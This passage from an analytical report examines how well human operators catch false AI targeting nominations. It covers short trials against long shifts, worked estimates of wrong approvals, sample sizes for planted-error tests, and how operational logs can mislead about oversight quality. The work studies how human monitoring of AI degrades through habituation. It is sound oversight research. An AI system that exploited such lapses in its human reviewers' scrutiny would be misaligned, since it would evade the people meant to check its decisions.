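Being observed probably raises the catch rate too, because people try harder when someone will see the result. In the earlier experiments, people kept better watch after an encouraging telephone call, under threat of electric shock and perhaps when they could win money, but none of these results isolates the effect of being observed.

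The effect of being watched also depends on what the observer wants. An experimenter who plants errors wants to know whether operators find them, while a commander may care more about how many targets they process. Being watched could therefore lead operators to catch more errors in a trial and fewer during operations. Researchers can reduce this difference by hiding the test in ordinary work, as they did at NORAD with simulated aircraft.

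Novelty has a less certain effect. People may examine an aid's advice closely simply because the aid is new. Dobos and colleagues also point to familiarity bias, a preference for methods people already know even when a new one is equally accurate. Either would make participants follow an unfamiliar aid less than they will after a few months. The cadets, for example, were sceptical at the start. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public leaned the other way. Months of correct advice could reduce that scepticism, particularly if operators never learn about the aid's errors.

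Four more differences probably raise the catch rate in a short trial. Participants are usually rested, have no task except judging the aid, know the trial will end within minutes and are new to the aid. Operators in sustained use work long shifts, often at night, answer messages between nominations, may be hours from relief and have used the software for months. Competing work has the clearest measured effect. It cut the share of an aid's failures that people caught from nearly all to as little as a third. The evidence on the other three differences comes mostly from reaction times, overall accuracy and attention, so it indicates the direction of the bias but not its size. For example, responding 18% more slowly does not mean approving 18% more false nominations.

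### Conditions that lower it

A short trial can also make people look worse than trained operators would be, most clearly because the participants lack practice. In the survey of 9,000, people who identified none of the five practice aircraft correctly changed their answers after more than 25% of the AI's recommendations, compared with 18% among people who identified all five. Analysts get far more training than five practice images. Someone who recognises the object at once can reject a bad nomination without having to decide whether to trust the machine.

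An unfamiliar display has a similar effect, since an operator looking for the right button has less attention for the evidence. Whole units can also improve after their first trial. The XVIII Airborne Corps's first experiment with Maven, in August 2020, did not go especially well, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, but by 2022 the system was central to the corps's targeting. Both the software and the soldiers had changed by then, so practice cannot explain all of the improvement. Still, an assessment based only on the first test would have been too pessimistic about the later team.

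The stakes in these trials are also low. West Point cadets received bonus points worth 0.1% of their course total for completing the survey, regardless of whether they identified the aircraft correctly. An operator who might kill civilians by mistake has a stronger reason to check again. The Israeli personnel were most reluctant to rely on the AI in the scenarios with the most collateral damage. If imagined deaths make people more cautious, real ones might have an even stronger effect.

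Three accidents suggest that high stakes do not reliably produce good judgement. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own mistaken judgement. In 2003 two accidents involving Patriot missile batteries killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute them partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and identification, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to its automatic settings. A survey without that kind of fear or time pressure could miss both the tendency to overrule a correct system and the tendency to accept a faulty one.

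Finally, people may rely on an aid too much at first and then learn to rely on it less. In the two-hour Florida simulation, students confirmed more recommendations than were correct early on and fewer by the end. A 15-minute trial would have covered only the period when they trusted the aid most. But those students could see the aid marking friendly tanks as enemies. Operators are much less likely to improve when errors are rare or hard to see, because they have little to learn from.

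### What US law asks of a test

The US legal definition of an operational test already covers two of these gaps, the choice of participants and the working conditions. Section 139 of title 10 of the US Code defines such a test as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for use in combat by "typical military users". Directive 3000.09 also calls for realistic operational testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

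A 12-minute survey of cadets is a research study and was never meant to meet the statutory standard for a realistic test, but that standard shows what an army would need to add before relying on such a result. If the typical user works a 12-hour shift and has had the software for six months, a realistic test needs some operators in their eleventh hour and some who have used the system for six months. The statutory definition does not specify hours on shift or months of experience, so test planners have to decide how closely the operators must match typical users in these respects.

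## From a short test result to an estimate for a full shift

A half-hour test measures how often operators catch false nominations during that half-hour. To plan operations, an army needs to know how many false nominations the same operators will approve over a 12-hour shift, after months of using the software. Nobody has measured that, but a rough estimate is still possible as long as each input is labeled as measured or assumed.

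### A worked example

The measured part of the example comes from the army drone simulation by Kelley and colleagues. At the slow event rate, accuracy fell from about 92% to 88% to roughly 80% in successive 15-minute blocks, then stayed there. The example treats these scores as catch rates.

The soldiers' results are only a stand-in for those of operators confirming machine nominations. The soldiers had no aid to agree with and nothing to approve, and they had to respond to every event, whereas a confirming operator has to pick out the few nominations that are wrong. The test conditions were also unusual. The soldiers had to sleep at least six hours the night before and avoid caffeine for 16 hours, and a sound prompted them every two minutes to rate their workload, which may have kept them more alert than a real watch would.

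The other inputs are assumptions. The operator handles 400 nominations in a 12-hour shift, spread evenly, and 5% of them (20) are false. Accuracy stays at the 80% plateau from the half-hour mark until the shift ends, and breaks restore nothing. The average catch rates are then:

- 30-minute test: (92 + 88) / 2 = 90%
- Two-hour watch: (92 + 88 + 6 × 80) / 8 = 82.5%
- 12-hour shift: (92 + 88 + 46 × 80) / 48 = 80.4%

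| Catch rate applied to the shift | Rate | False nominations approved, of 20 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-minute test | 90% | 2.0 | Measured, as accuracy on another task |
| Two-hour watch | 82.5% | 3.5 | Measured, as accuracy on another task |
| 12-hour shift without recovery | 80.4% | 3.9 | Assumes that the plateau lasts |
| The same, after weeks of experience (× 0.9) | 72.4% | 5.5 | Assumed factor |
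| The same, after weeks of experience (× 0.7) | 56.3% | 8.7 | Assumed factor |

The half-hour test understates the number of wrong approvals by almost half, mostly because it stops too early. A two-hour test would have predicted 3.5 of the 3.9 wrong approvals.

The last two hours of the shift could be worse than the plateau, since the trainee radiologists' rate of major discrepancies doubled at that point. If an operator's misses also doubled then, from 20% to 40%, the average catch rate would drop to 77.1%, with 4.6 wrong approvals over the shift. Breaks would raise the catch rate, and an operator who recovered fully every two hours would stay at 82.5%.

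### Weeks of experience

The factors 0.9 and 0.7 are guesses about how months of working with a usually correct aid affect checking. At 0.9, experience adds 1.6 wrong approvals per shift, slightly fewer than the 1.9 that time on task adds. At 0.7, it adds 4.8. Experience adds more wrong approvals than time on task at any factor below about 0.88. The two guesses differ by 3.2 wrong approvals, more than the whole time-on-task effect taken from the soldiers, so the estimate depends most on an input that nobody has measured.

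Earlier experiments give little help in choosing the factor. MIT students who supervised simulated vehicles gave the screen their full attention 0.83 times as much in the second session as in the first, but their scores did not change significantly. In the life-support experiment, students who had seen the aid fail were 1.2 times as likely as the others to catch its final error. That ratio would raise the catch rate in the example to about 96% and cut the wrong approvals to 0.7 per shift. So the factor could be above or below 1, depending on whether operators get to see the errors.

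Multiplying the effects of time on shift and experience also assumes that experience reduces catches by the same proportion at every hour. The product counts some losses twice if experienced operators approve the same subtle cases that tired ones miss, and it counts too few if months of easy approvals also make people tire of checking sooner within a shift.

### If scrutiny does not fall

Two findings support running the example with no decline. The same soldiers showed no significant drop at the fast event rate on their first day, and England's mammogram readers detected cancers at a roughly steady rate. If the operator's catch rate stays at 90% through the shift and the following months, 2.0 false nominations get through per shift, which matches the estimate from the short test.

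Over 100 shifts, the operator whose catch rate does not decline approves 200 false nominations. Time on task alone raises that to about 390, and the pessimistic factor for experience raises it to about 870. An army could not tell from one shift which of these operators it had, because an operator whose catch rate had dropped to 80.4% would, by chance, still approve two or fewer of the 20 false nominations on about one shift in five.

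### How many cases a test needs

Power is the chance that a test detects a drop that really exists. The usual formula for comparing two rates gives the number of false nominations needed in each period:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a change that isn't there to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. For a drop from 90% to 80%, n is 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or 196. If 5% of nominations are false, operators have to judge 3,920 nominations in each period to see 196 false ones.

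| Drop in catch rate | Where it occurs in the example | False nominations per period | All nominations per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% to 88% | Between the halves of a 30-minute test | 878 | 17,560 |
| 90% to 80% | Between a short test and the plateau | 196 | 3,920 |
| 80.4% to 72.4% | Experience, factor 0.9 | 433 | 8,660 |
| 80.4% to 56.3% | Experience, factor 0.7 | 54 | 1,080 |

The review *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* recommends at least 30 minutes of measurement to confirm a vigilance decrement, which is a bare minimum. In the example, a 30-minute test ends just as the catch rate reaches its plateau, so the tester sees only the small early drop and needs more than four times as many cases to establish it.

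In the bottom row, a severe loss from experience would be the easiest of these changes to detect. It has gone unmeasured because hardly anyone has tested the same people months apart, although such a test would not have to be enormous.

A practical test has to plant false nominations, because waiting for the software's own mistakes would take far too long. At 400 nominations per shift, a half-hour contains fewer than one false nomination on average. Without planted ones, comparing the first half-hour of a shift with the last would take about 235 operator-shifts.

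### Several cases from one operator

The figures above treat every case as independent. But a careful operator is careful on most cases, so 20 decisions from one person carry less information than one decision from each of 20 people. As the *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* explains for trials that assign whole hospitals to a treatment, ignoring this kind of resemblance understates the uncertainty and leaves the study too small. The remedy is to multiply the sample by a design effect:

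DE = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of false nominations each operator judges per period, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between two decisions by the same operator. With m = 20 and an assumed ρ of 0.05, DE is 1.95. The number of cases needed rises from 196 to 382, which takes 20 operators. Giving each operator more cases lowers the number of operators needed, but only to about ten when ρ is 0.05.

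Testing the same people in both periods recovers some of the loss, since each operator then serves as their own comparison. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives a formula for trials in which the same groups go through both conditions. In the notation used here it reads:

DE = 1 + (m − 1)ρ − mη

The new term, η (eta), is the correlation between the same operator's decisions in the two periods. If η is 0.04, DE falls to 1.15, and 12 operators are enough. A high η means that operators keep their ranking, so those who were careful in week one are still the careful ones in month four.

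Nobody has published either correlation for confirming operators. *Communicating benign biopsy results by telephone in the NHS Breast Screening Programme*, a British trial, had the same problem and cautiously set the correlation between periods to zero. An army could do the same for its first test, include at least 20 operators, and use the results to plan the next test.

### Testing all three clocks

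One study with those 20 operators could measure the effects of time on task, hours on shift and weeks of experience. On each shift, testers would plant two false nominations in the first two hours and two in the last two hours. One of each pair would appear soon after the operator sits down, and the other after at least 45 minutes of unbroken work. Over ten shifts, each operator would see 40 planted cases, with 20 early in the shift and 20 late, and 20 soon after sitting down and 20 after a long stretch of work. Four months later, the operators would do another ten shifts.

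Planting four false nominations in a 400-nomination shift raises the false share only from 5% to about 6%. The small increase matters because people in the laboratory work became readier to report errors when they met more of them.

Several details decide whether the comparison means anything:

- **Images.** Half the operators should see one set of planted images in the first round and the other set in the second, and the rest should see them in reverse order. Otherwise a harder set could pass for a decline.
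- **Tiredness that builds up over months.** The second round should include people with the same months of shift work who are new to the software. If they catch more errors than the veterans, accumulated fatigue is an unlikely explanation.
- **Normal duties.** Operators should keep their usual competing work, such as messages and reports.
- **The finish.** Planted cases should run on for weeks without an announced end. Testers should report the last half-hour of each shift separately because of the end spurt.

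Testers should also withhold the results from operators until the second round is over. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* describes an experiment with 595 students, some of whom were told during ten-second breaks between blocks how well they had just done. As the title indicates, such feedback can reduce the decline in vigilance, so operators who heard their scores would no longer represent crews who never do. The drawback of withholding results is that operators may repeat the same mistake for months. Giving a separate group their results would let testers measure the effect of feedback over the same period.

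If an operator approves a planted target, the system must intercept it before any fire order so that it never reaches a weapon. This is a reason to begin in large exercises rather than in a war.

### What airports have learned about planted errors

Airports already plant errors by projecting stored threat images onto X-rays of real bags. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 professional screeners from a European airport with an average hit rate of 88% rated 600 of these images. They judged that 34% had either a visible flaw, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

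In the worst case, where screeners recognised all of those as fakes and caught every one, their hit rate on the realistic images would be about 82%. Only 14% of the images looked artificial overall to the raters, and using that figure instead gives 86%. Either way, a planted test can overstate hit rates by several percentage points, about as much as some of the declines it is meant to detect.

The flaws were more common when the software projected a threat onto loose items in a tray (65%) than onto a bag (8%). A targeting test would need the same care with context, because a launcher pasted into a school car park might look wrong for reasons unrelated to the launcher. Screeners also have a motive to learn what the fakes look like, because at many airports those who fall below a minimum score must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

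The airport system is also meant to improve screeners' detection, and that purpose conflicts with measurement. It makes threats more frequent and gives screeners immediate feedback, both of which should help them detect more. An army that copied the whole scheme would learn the catch rate of operators who get planted errors and feedback, and could not apply that rate to units that get neither.

### What operational logs can reveal

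A targeting console can record every click, so logs seem like an easier way to follow scrutiny over months. Mitchell and colleagues propose several warning signs to watch for in people who supervise AI agents: reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same, reviews do not get longer when the work becomes more complex, disagreement with the system declines, or the reviewer stops asking for more information as the stakes rise. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and is subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people have a reason to aim for it. For example, an operator who knows that fast approvals trigger an inquiry can wait before clicking.

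The largest test of such signs, *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), followed 400 people who reviewed code written by AI agents, using 11,429 reviews from January to July 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Requests for changes fell from 11.2% in the first tenth of reviews to 5.6% in the last tenth, and comments per review fell by 22%. Over roughly the same months, approvals of human-written code in the same projects declined, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general.

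The researchers favour habituation as the explanation, mainly because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. That evidence is weaker than it appears, because comments usually point out problems. Better code would therefore lead to more approvals and fewer comments even if reviewers were just as careful. The AI agents received updates during those months, and the study didn't measure the quality of their code.

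Review time was misleading as well. The median wait between submission and review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but most of it was probably time in a queue, so the increase isn't good evidence of more thorough reviews. A targeting log should therefore start the clock when the operator opens a case, not when the case arrives. Even then, a shorter review isn't necessarily worse, as the mammogram readers showed. Review time is most useful for setting a minimum, since nobody can compare a drone image with radar and signals intelligence in one second.

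Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, tested whether the wording of the comments in the same reviews revealed the change. Four standard measures, including variety of vocabulary and technical detail, showed no steady decline while approvals rose. An army that audited operators' written justifications for signs of carelessness could miss this kind of change completely. The rise in approvals was gradual, but an average over 400 people would look gradual even if each of them had changed abruptly at a different time.

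The rejection rate is the most tempting figure to watch, and its meaning depends on the machine. If a share q of nominations is false, the operator rejects

R = qH + (1 − q)F

of them, where H is the catch rate and F the false rejection rate. The log records only R. The invented figures below show how two very different changes produce the same fall.

| In a shift of 400 | False nominations | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Rejections | False nominations approved |
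|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 20 | 90% | 5% | 37 | 2.0 |
| Later, better software | 8 | 90% | 5% | 27 | 0.8 |
| Later, less careful operator | 20 | 70% | 3.4% | 27 | 6.0 |

A commander who saw rejections drop from 37 to 27 could not tell whether the number of errors the operators let through had fallen by more than half or tripled.

A further complication is that people may change how they supervise as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's figures showing that new users of its coding agent let it run without approving each step in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users did so in more than 40%, but they also interrupted it more often. They had stopped checking every step and begun to watch for trouble, which works for code that someone can stop and repair, but not for a strike after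 launch. People can also be active without scrutinising what they see. Some of the AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described staying busy in an exchange without thinking about its content, and the researchers found no single behaviour that consistently marked good or bad oversight.

Logs are more informative when the machine stays the same. An army could replay a fixed set of old nominations with known answers every few months, so that any change in the rejection rate on that set would come from the operators. It could also compare veterans with newcomers on the same day and the same software, since better software should lower rejections in both groups. An independent audit like the one in the earlier example would be more informative still, if the auditors had evidence beyond what the operator had already misread.
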